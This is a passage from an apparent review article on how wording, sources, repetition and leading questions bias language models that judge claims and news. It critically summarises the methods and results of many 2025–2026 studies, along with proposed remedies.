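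The title attributes the biases to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so it is safer to call the cause "the base model". Some biases were also close to zero with one random seed and much stronger with another, so the results from a single tuned model may partly reflect chance.

The finding covers general instruction data. Narrower fine-tuning may have larger effects, and perhaps did in the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

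In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) deliberately biased models while fine-tuning them to check claims. They reduced the penalty for accepting false claims written in one chosen style, such as an appeal to authority. With certain settings, the models accepted different false claims than before, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who checks only overall accuracy after fine-tuning could miss this change.

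### Changing activations and adding warnings

Pretraining a new base model is very expensive, so most proposed remedies work on an existing one. Some target a single problem, for example by supplying the article behind a headline or training the model to resist repetition or persuasion. Others are meant to reduce many biases at once.

A change meant to help a model detect misinformation can lower its ratings of false claims without helping it tell them from true ones. Suppose a model rates true claims 5 out of 7 for believability and false claims 4. A warning that lowers only the rating for false claims, to 3, has made the model better at telling the two apart, whereas one that lowers both ratings by a point has only made the model rate claims lower overall. A test that uses only false claims can't distinguish these outcomes, because their rating falls from 4 to 3 in both.

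Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce bias by changing activations as the model answered. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and calculated the average difference in activations. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference during new tasks:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activations, v is the average difference, and α is the strength of the change. The best settings reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. Unmodified models scored 0.5, so a 28% reduction leaves a score of about 0.36.

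How much the changes harmed other abilities depended on the model. Llama's average score across 25 tests of these abilities fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers targeted judgement biases such as anchoring, and by 10.8 points when they targeted biases caused by the form of the information, such as the order of two products. It fell by about one point or less when they targeted stereotypes or the tendency to choose the first option.

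Changing the activations in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from simply disturbing the network, so the result is weak evidence that the researchers had located the biases. None of the bias tests measured whether the models became better at telling true claims from false ones.

Written instructions worked well against some biases and badly against others. They made the models much less likely to favour the first option but slightly worse on judgement tasks.

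Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues tested more specific warnings in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a conference paper from May 2026. They took 937 yes-or-no questions and added a hint towards the wrong answer. In one version the user favoured that answer, in another a recent news article supported it, and in a third everyone else had chosen it. QwQ, a reasoning model that could look up Wikipedia articles on cognitive biases, identified the type of bias and wrote a warning to place after the prompt.

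Average accuracy rose in all five models tested: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V2. The paper shows the gains in a chart but doesn't state their size. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 even did better with both the hint and the warning than with neither.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint was always wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a model could score 100% by always giving the opposite answer to the hint. The warnings may have improved the models' reasoning or only taught them to distrust the user. Making half of the hints correct would help separate these explanations by showing whether the models also reject good advice. The researchers also did not test whether the warnings harm answers to ordinary questions.

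The warnings helped least when the user stated an opinion, which was also the hint that reduced accuracy most. QwQ often failed to recognise these prompts as biased. It scored 0.12 at detecting them and 1.00 at detecting the bandwagon effect, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

### Training on logic games

In *LogicJitter*, Herranz-Celotti and Viviani (2026) tried to improve misinformation detection by training models on logic puzzles. A program generates problems in arithmetic, cause and effect, formal grammar and spatial reasoning, half of them with errors. Invented characters, such as "a socialist from another region", then give their opinions on the solution. Whether a character is right is random, so the model can't do well by trusting authority figures or the majority. In the full version, the problem then changes and the characters comment again.

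The researchers added these puzzles to the training data for three misinformation datasets and tested two small models, GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and Llama-3.2 1B. PubHealth contains health claims, VitaminC contains claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and ISOT contains real and fake news articles. The table shows accuracy with and without the full set of puzzles.

| Model and training | PubHealth | VitaminC | ISOT |
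|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, usual data only | 31.4% | 55.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-2, with puzzles | 31.4% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, usual data only | 60.7% | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, with puzzles | 42.6% | 50.0% | 75.4% |

Accuracy rose clearly in only two of these six comparisons and fell by 18 points in another, although Herranz-Celotti and Viviani describe the improvement as consistent. A simpler version of the puzzles, with errors but no characters or revisions, raised Llama's accuracy on PubHealth to 69.0%. But only 30.6% of PubHealth's claims are true, so a program that called every claim false would also score about 69%. Accuracy alone cannot show whether Llama learned to recognise false health claims or simply to answer "false" more often.

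The characters were meant to teach the models to ignore social cues, but they did not clearly help either. Adding them to the puzzles with errors lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. The experiment did not measure whether the training reduced cognitive biases or damaged other abilities. Both models are also far smaller than those a platform would probably use today.

### The misinformation playbook

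Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a briefing on persuasion strategies as a remedy, using both true and false claims. They identified 13 groups of strategies, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories, from 214,646 fact-checked claims. The briefing described how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

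In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini simulated 50 US adults, using profiles based on real survey responses. As each adult, it rated the believability of 280 claims from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. All 280 claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023.

Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 4.03 on average and false ones 3.25. With the full briefing, the average rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones, so the model had not simply become more sceptical. The probability that it rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from about 68% to about 81%. Prompting the model to think about accuracy did not help.

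Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones without the reminder. When it played the same 50 people and learned only about the strategies, its average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false claims did not fall. The gap halved, from 0.88 to 0.44 points. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. These figures cover only claims about which Gemini reported having no factual knowledge. A developer who teaches a detector to spot manipulative language could therefore make it worse at telling true claims from false ones, since true claims can use the same language.

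Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. The true and false claims came from different kinds of writer, so the briefing may have worked partly by helping the model tell GPT-4o's writing from that of journalists and officials. The briefing also required the model to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, which the other briefings did not.

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to 749 real US adults. The full briefing widened the gap between their belief in true claims and their belief in false ones by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated, the gap widened by 1.29 points. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap among real people widened by 0.42 points, and their belief in true claims did not fall.

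## Experiments that change the wording of news and claims

To test a detector on the work it will do, researchers have to reword real headlines, articles and claims. This is harder than changing an anchor in a budget question, because a new wording can also change the information. "Bus crash kills 12" and "A dozen die in horror crash" report the same deaths, but "Emergency crews save 30 after bus crash" adds the rescues and leaves out the deaths. If a model's rating changes, researchers have to work out whether the tone or the facts caused it.

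### Five versions of the same headline

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, first measured how often news outlets use loaded wording. They collected 63,926 Chinese headlines published between January and September 2026 by Xinhua, China News Service and Jingchu Net, and graded each on five levels, from plain description to several kinds of manipulation at once. The top two levels, which start with suspense or threat, made up 6.8% of Xinhua's headlines and 17.2% of Jingchu Net's. Health news had the largest share of any topic, at 25.2%. The most common device was a shocking number, which appeared in 20.7% of all headlines.

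They then wrote five versions of a headline for each of 30 real and 30 invented events:

- an objective version
- a version with a negative verb
- a version with emotional wording and an approximate number
- a positive version
- a version in the passive voice.

Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. Zhou and Zhang sampled every rating five times and collected 16,591 valid answers. The experiment also included 29 pairs of published headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline, and a condition in which the model also received the body of the article.

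The table shows how many points the ratings shifted from those for the objective version, and how much of the shift in severity disappeared when the model also had the article.

| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional version | Severity, positive version | Severity shift removed by the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
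| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

### Misleadingness and severity

The misleadingness rating is weaker evidence of bias than the other rating, because a headline that exaggerates really is more misleading than one that does not, and a good detector should rate it higher. All four models did so, and they also rated the manipulative headline in the published pairs as more misleading, by 0.59 to 1.32 points on average. These results could show that the models correctly detected misleading headlines.

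Severity ratings, by contrast, should not depend on the headline, because the event is the same. Yet the emotional version raised them by 0.65 to 0.88 points and the positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. In every model, the average rating of the same events differed by more than a point between these two versions, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart.

The models also rated the positive headlines as more misleading than the objective ones, but still rated the events behind them as less severe. Recognising the spin evidently did not stop it from influencing them. Zhou and Zhang sampled the two ratings separately, so asking about spin and then severity in the same prompt might reduce this influence.

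Even a change in the severity rating can be reasonable, because a model that sees only a headline has to guess from the words how bad the event was, and alarming words are usually some evidence of an alarming event. The emotional version also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, which may have caused part of the shift. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that several of their versions changed more than one feature, and they describe this result as a joint effect.

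Once a model has the full article, the headline should add almost nothing, so any shift that remains is hard to justify. Providing the article removed between 54% and 80% of the shift. If those percentages apply to the emotional version, about 0.16 points remained for DeepSeek and 0.35 for MiMo. Much of the original shift may therefore have been a reasonable guess from very little information, and the rest a smaller bias. Either way, a platform's detector should read the article before it rates the event.

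The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Anything unusual about a headline affects all five answers to it, so the number of events matters more than the number of answers, and there were only 60 events. A few events with especially dramatic headlines could account for much of an average. Zhou and Zhang report no confidence intervals that allow for differences between events, and they warn that a fuller analysis could change the range of the results. The four models agree, but this does not remove the uncertainty because they all rated the same headlines.

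Twenty people also rated headlines for the real events. Each rated 30 headlines, one per event, for a total of 600 ratings. They rated headlines with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than the objective ones. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 1.18 points, which is too wide to show whether people react more or less than the models do. The comparison covers only misleadingness, so it doesn't show whether the wording would also have changed people's severity ratings, which would be a clearer sign of bias.

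### The tone of a whole article

Tone can also affect whether a model judges an article to be true. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) used a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The rewritten articles were then given to several detectors, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and smaller models trained specifically to detect fake news. The detectors tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake.

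Judging news by its tone may work quite well when nobody has disguised the articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite earlier research that found a link between negative sentiment and fake news. But tone stops being a useful clue when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite a false story in a calm voice, which takes seconds. A detector that depends on tone can therefore score well on a standard test and still be easy to fool.

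Their remedy, AdSent, uses a language model to rewrite each article in a neutral tone, both when training the detector and before it judges a new article. In tests on three datasets, Tahmasebi and colleagues found AdSent more accurate and more robust than competing methods. However, a rewrite may drop or alter a fact that the verdict depends on.

### Genuine entertainment news

A detector that distrusts vivid writing could also harm honest publishers. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with 1,800 genuine articles from GossipCop, a dataset made up mostly of celebrity stories. Of these, 1,421 were entertainment gossip and 379 were hard news, such as a report on the toxicology findings after Prince's death. Four models judged whether each article was real or fake, with no other evidence.

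DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. GPT-5.2 did the same for 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected no more than 1.5% of either kind, with no significant difference between them. (This comparison used only genuine articles, so it does not show how well any of the models catch fake ones.)

The entertainment articles and the hard news reported different events, so this was not a paired-prompt test. To find out whether style caused the gap, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek labelled five of the 50 fake before the rewrite and five after, although not the same five. The number GPT-5.2 labelled fake rose from 11 to 16.

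These results suggest that style is not the whole explanation, but the rewriting changed more than style. The new versions were about 40% shorter and kept only about half of the original names. GPT-5.2 may have judged the rewritten articles more suspicious because they had lost details that made them believable.

Lai also read the reasons that the two suspicious models gave for 85 of their mistakes. In about a third, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in about a quarter it treated entertainment journalism in general as untrustworthy. The first reason has some merit, because a model that cannot look anything up cannot confirm that two actors have separated. But an unconfirmed story is not necessarily fake, and the prompt offered only "real" and "fake". An option such as "cannot tell" might have removed some of these errors. The models may also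 have recognised more of the hard news from their training text.

When Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, the model corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms and caught about as many fake articles as before (53.9%, compared with 51.3%). In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected three of 33 false alarms but introduced seven new ones.

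Some of DeepSeek's corrections may have been due to chance. Before testing the new prompt, Lai sent the original prompt again for all 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake. DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of them (37.8%), even at temperature 0. Lai then measured the improvement on the other 155. DeepSeek had called these fake twice, so its verdicts on them were probably more stable, but a third run of the original prompt would have shown how many corrections to expect without the new instruction.

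### Questions that assume an answer

The wording of the question can also influence a model, even when the text it is judging stays the same. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with 54,756 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to file the claim against. Experts classified this as a question about courts. The model might then be asked "Is this a courts question?", which names the right category, or "Is this a consumer question?", which names a wrong one.

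The researchers also varied whether the question was negated and where the assumption appeared. The right answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is no, so a model that agrees with everything gets it wrong. The assumption could be in the question itself, in a reason attached to the question (such as "based on the user asking how to file the action"), or in both.

Nine open models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions on law, finance and medicine. They had to answer in a few tokens, which left no room for reasoning. With four options and a neutral question, they were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70% to 90% when the question favoured the right answer. When it favoured a wrong answer, most models did worse than on the neutral question, although Mistral 24B and Phi-4 did slightly better.

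The next table shows multiple-choice accuracy for three families of models when the assumption was only in the question.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% |

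The smaller models do better in the first column mainly because they gave whatever answer the question suggested. The larger Llama model's results improved much less when the question suggested the right answer and worsened much less when it suggested a wrong one. A test that used only questions naming the right answer would have favoured the models most easily swayed by the wording.

A misleading reason attached to the question seemed to do little harm. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 85%, higher than on the neutral questions. However, the published templates for these questions still include the right answer, as in "Is this a courts question, based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store?" That hint may have outweighed the misleading reason, so the result is weak evidence that models can resist a false premise.

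On the yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 52% to 61%, not far above what a model would score by always saying yes. Most models were also more accurate when the right answer was yes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found the opposite tendency in moral dilemmas, where models favoured no, so a developer cannot assume which answer a model will prefer.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered all the yes-or-no questions correctly for any case. Even a fairly accurate model would rarely do so, because each case had about 63 such questions on average. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only about 4% of cases. With multiple-choice questions, where each case had fewer versions, the models got everything right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

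The published results combine law, finance and medicine, so they do not show whether a leading question does more damage in one field than in another. Kim and colleagues report robotics separately, using GPT-4.1 mini to plan household tasks in a simulator. The researchers added a purpose that either suited the instruction ("For decoration, put the candle on the table") or conflicted with it ("For clearing the table, put the candle on the table"). The model completed 55% of the task on average with a suitable purpose and 52% with a conflicting one, compared with 56% when neither was added. The gap was seven points for tasks with spatial constraints and absent for tasks without constraints. A person might hesitate over a conflicting purpose too, so even this small difference is not clearly a bias.

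None of the cases involved misinformation, and most of the models were small or old by late 2026. But a misinformation detector's prompt can contain the same kind of assumption, for example if it is worded "Explain why this post is misleading" rather than "Is this post accurate or misleading?"

### False medical claims in notes and posts

The largest experiment on the wording of false claims concerns medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. (The hospital's announcement, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and just over a million prompts. The larger counts also appear in a text from *The Lancet* reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.)

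The claims came from three collections, which a summary on the website HealthManagement.org, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, describes in some detail:

- real hospital discharge notes, in each of which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation
- 140 social media posts containing health myths, which physicians chose from more than 760 posts on two public forums
- simulated cases containing a false claim, which two physicians checked. There were 300 of these.

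When asked neutrally to look for errors, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 prompts (31.7%), according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, an interview with one of the senior researchers. They accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those in social media posts, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many prompts came from each collection.

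In the announcement from Mount Sinai, Eyal Klang, another of the senior researchers, concluded that the style of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. The comparison between notes and posts cannot establish this, because the two collections contained different claims. The posts contained popular myths, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included many rebuttals of such myths. The false recommendations in the notes were new and much subtler, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. Each also appeared in a real note, where the surrounding text gave little sign that it was false.

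An article by Henry Miller on Science-Based Medicine says the researchers put "the same false claims" into the casual style of Reddit posts, but they collected the posts separately. The results for the simulated cases are also difficult to explain by style alone, because the models accepted few of the false claims in these cases even though their content was clinical too. A better test would present every claim in both styles, with the garlic remedy in a discharge note and the advice about milk in a Reddit post.

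### Ten kinds of faulty argument

The framing test in the same experiment is closer to a paired-prompt test, because the researchers kept the claim and changed the argument around it. They presented each claim once neutrally and ten times with a different logical fallacy each time. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim or had no significant effect. The largest change came from an appeal to popularity, which reduced acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the example "The following statement is supported by many people".

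In Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, by contrast, many models were more likely to agree with an opinion when the prompt said that most coworkers held it. The subject may explain the difference. Warnings about health myths often begin by noting how many people believe them, so a model could have learned to treat a medical claim's popularity as evidence against it.

Every case contained a false claim, so the drop in acceptance may reflect general suspicion rather than better judgement. There is some evidence of general suspicion. When the researchers asked whether a text contained a logical fallacy, the models wrongly found one in as many as 62% of the neutral prompts. Testing true recommendations with the same framings would show whether "many people support this" also leads models to reject good advice.

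Two framings instead raised acceptance. It rose to about 35% when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and to about 34% with a slippery-slope argument, which warned of serious consequences for anyone who ignored the claim. Both framings raised acceptance in the discharge notes but made no material difference in the social media posts. In the simulated cases, the appeal to authority raised acceptance, and circular reasoning raised it slightly.

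These increases are only two or three percentage points overall, and the prompts differed in more than the framing. In the examples in Science-Based Medicine, the neutral prompt has the instruction to "indicate if it contains any medically incorrect information", while the prompt with the senior clinician has the question "Do you consider this statement medically correct?" A model that tends to answer yes would reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second. Leading questions strongly affected the models that Kim and colleagues tested, so the change of question could account for the whole increase. Using the same question in both prompts would show whether the framing itself has an effect.

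Susceptibility to the false claims varied more between models than between framings. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the claims, while the small Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models fine-tuned for medicine generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One of them, MediPhi, had a susceptibility of 0%, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost every prompt. A hospital therefore could not choose a suitable model by this score alone.

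HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* summarises an invited commentary by Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, psychologists at the University of Cambridge. They suggested fine-tuning a model on false health claims while explicitly instructing it to produce misinformation. This is meant to teach the model to connect such claims with that instruction, so that it is more likely to reject them when the instruction is absent. Omar and colleagues did not test this, but their collections could provide part of the test if someone added true claims to check that the model still accepts sound medical advice.

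## Experiments that change the named source or repeat the claim

In the medical experiment, the question changed along with the senior clinician's endorsement, so the effect of the endorsement alone is unknown. An experiment can isolate the effect of the source by keeping the text and the question the same and changing only the named author. Other experiments keep the source the same and repeat the claim. Both kinds are relevant to misinformation detectors, whose input often includes a byline and which may retrieve many copies of one story.

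### One statement under ten bylines

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models rate the same opinions attributed to different sources. The detailed figures come from the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, which has the same numbers of topics, statements and ratings as the article.

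The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner (the R1 model), xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty, stating the position it judged correct. This produced 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 and briefly explained the rating.

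Four models each rated 4,800 statements ten times, using a different version of the prompt each time, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One version named no source. The other nine attributed the statement to "a person", a person from the United States, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. Most of these attributions were false.

With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. When the prompt named "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek's, the only Chinese model's, fell most, by 6.18 points on a 100-point scale. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22, Mistral's by 4.51 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller one was. The test compared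 the ranks of the ratings rather than their averages, so a few very large drops may account for most of Mistral's average drop.

The effect depended on the topic. DeepSeek's ratings of statements about Ukraine fell by 23.19 points under the Chinese byline, but its ratings of statements about Gaza rose by 1.17. There was no visible effect on environmental topics. On healthcare, the American byline lowered ratings the most, particularly Grok 2's. A general distrust of Chinese authors would not produce this pattern.

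The design was also better at detecting drops in agreement than rises. The statements expressed positions that language models considered right, so other models mostly agreed with them and the ratings had little room to increase. Statements that the models initially rated near 50% would better test whether a byline can also make a text more acceptable.

Whether the byline named a human or a machine made very little difference to the ratings. Compared with no source, the label "an LLM" lowered Mistral's ratings by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.60. The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, describes this as models trusting humans more than other AIs, which is a strong claim to base on differences of less than one point.

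Naming a particular model may matter more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models scored blog posts under true and false labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude and Gemini are real products, so the judges may have been responding to their reputations.

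### A rating of 85 and a rating of 0

In the preprint's most striking example, DeepSeek rated a statement written by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent country. It gave the statement 85 out of 100 when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0 when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". DeepSeek explained the 85 mainly by the argument's coherence. For the 0, it wrote that the statement went against the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle.

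Grok 2 similarly changed its rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare. It gave the statement 95 when the source was "a person" and 0 when the source was "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American healthcare system.

In both cases the model was asked whether it agreed with the text, but it seems to have judged whether the text was typical of someone from that country. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and then judge the text from that position. They also suggest that developers' later training may reward models for repeating official views on sensitive subjects. Telling a model to ignore whether a view is typical of its author would help show whether it had misunderstood the task.

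These examples are extreme, and each rating is a single answer that might change if the researchers sent the prompt again. The averages are a better guide to how a system would behave. The press release says that DeepSeek reduced its agreement "by up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan. This figure matches neither the 24-point average nor the 85-point example, and the release does not explain which comparison it refers to.

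DeepSeek mentioned the author's nationality in its explanation, but other models often leave out the label that changed their answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and briefly justify the choice. They labelled each answer with a type of author and then swapped the labels. The models tended to prefer answers labelled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown", but mentioned these labels in no more than about 2% of their justifications.

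Labels giving a date had a larger effect. When Claude 3 Haiku compared pieces of creative writing, swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often it chose the first piece by 71 percentage points, yet it never mentioned the date. A platform that checks for source bias by reading a detector's explanations would therefore miss much of it. Changing the byline and comparing the ratings would be a better test.

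Germani and Spitale measured agreement with opinions, and well-informed people can disagree about what Taiwan's status should be, so none of this shows that a byline changes a verdict on a factual claim. A misinformation detector has to decide whether a statement such as "Taiwan holds its own elections" is true, and the author's nationality might change a model's answer to that kind of question much less often.

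### Invented sources and conflicting facts

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which of two conflicting sources a model follows on factual questions when it has no other way to find the answer. Real facts would not work, because a model might have learned them in training. Real publishers would also be a problem, because models may already favour some of them. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai et al., 2025) found that models favoured outlets they identified as left-leaning, even though they did not favour left-leaning content as such.

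The researchers therefore used 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities. For each, they made copies of its description with one detail changed to something equally plausible, such as a different nationality or date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They also invented the sources: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts with names like "@GrantedMortal7505".

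The prompt showed the two descriptions as tables and asked a question that they answered differently, with the conflicting details as options A and B. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of each option and did not let the models reason first.

They measured the influence of the sources with a source preference score, SP:

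SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses option A. Subtracting the probability measured without sources removes any preference the model already had for that option. The researchers also presented every pair of tables in both orders and averaged the results.

In an invented example, a model that tends to choose whichever table comes first gives that table's answer a probability of 60% when neither table has a source. Naming a government agency above the first table and a social media account above the second raises this to 75%, so SP for the government is 15 points. When the government's table comes second, the probability of its answer rises from 40% without sources to 55% with them. SP is again 15 points, so the model's preference for the first table doesn't affect the score.

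All 13 models preferred information with any kind of source to information labelled "No source available". They tended to prefer the government, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both the government and newspapers to either private individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The age and gender of a private individual had only weak effects.

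Most models rarely declined to choose between the two tables. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the best answer when neither table had a source, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 25%. The highest probability was only 59.4%, from Qwen2.5 32B. Naming the sources did not consistently make models more or less likely to choose this option.

Models' direct answers about which source is more credible do not reliably predict their behaviour. The researchers compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 cases across the 13 models. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the two were in opposite directions.

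### Copies count for more than sources

The researchers then tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for government sources. The prompt attributed one answer to a government agency and the other to social media, and presented the social media answer in one of three ways. The table shows how much each presentation changed SP on average, compared with a prompt that presented each answer once.

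| How the prompt presented the social media answer | Average change in SP |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 points |
| Two accounts named above one shared table | 6.17 points |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer.

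The result depended almost entirely on how many times the text appeared. A model that counted sources would have treated both prompts with two accounts the same way and ignored the second copy from a single account. Repeating a table that had no source was also often enough to outweigh a named source.

A small effect would sometimes have been enough to reverse a model's preference. Gemma-3-4B, for example, initially preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points. The average change of about 30 points is better evidence than a reversal that repetition matters, because it does not depend on how strong the original preference was.

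A platform could remove copies from its search results before the model reads them. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but websites may reword the stories they copy. Removing every similar page could also discard reports by journalists who checked the story independently.

### Repetition in a news feed

Repetition has a less consistent effect when a model rates a single claim. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, told four models to act as social media users. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed, and could comment on or share the posts. It then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers did this with 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings.

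Some ratings were for truth and others for importance, interest or sentiment. The other ratings are a useful comparison because people also tend to like familiar things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises every rating, its effect is not specific to truth. The table shows the average difference between repeated and new statements for two of the ratings.

| Model | Truth | Importance |
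|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a large repetition effect that was strongest for truth ratings. Repetition raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, which fits a mere-exposure effect better than an illusory truth effect. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

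Llama-3.1-8B can be compared across studies because Schuster and colleagues tested it too. It preferred the repeated answer when it had to choose between two conflicting facts, but repetition raised its truth ratings by only a tenth of a point. A model that shows little repetition bias on one test could therefore show more on another.

The experiment has two weaknesses. It compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had not seen at all, so a single exposure might have had the same effect as five. Also, if a model shared a post approvingly, its comment stayed in the prompt, and the model may later have rated the statement to match that comment.

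### Instructions and training against repetition

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of the sources.

Their other remedy was to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B. They kept the original model as a teacher and trained a copy, the student, to give the same probabilities as the teacher had given before any repetition. The training minimised this quantity:

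L = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

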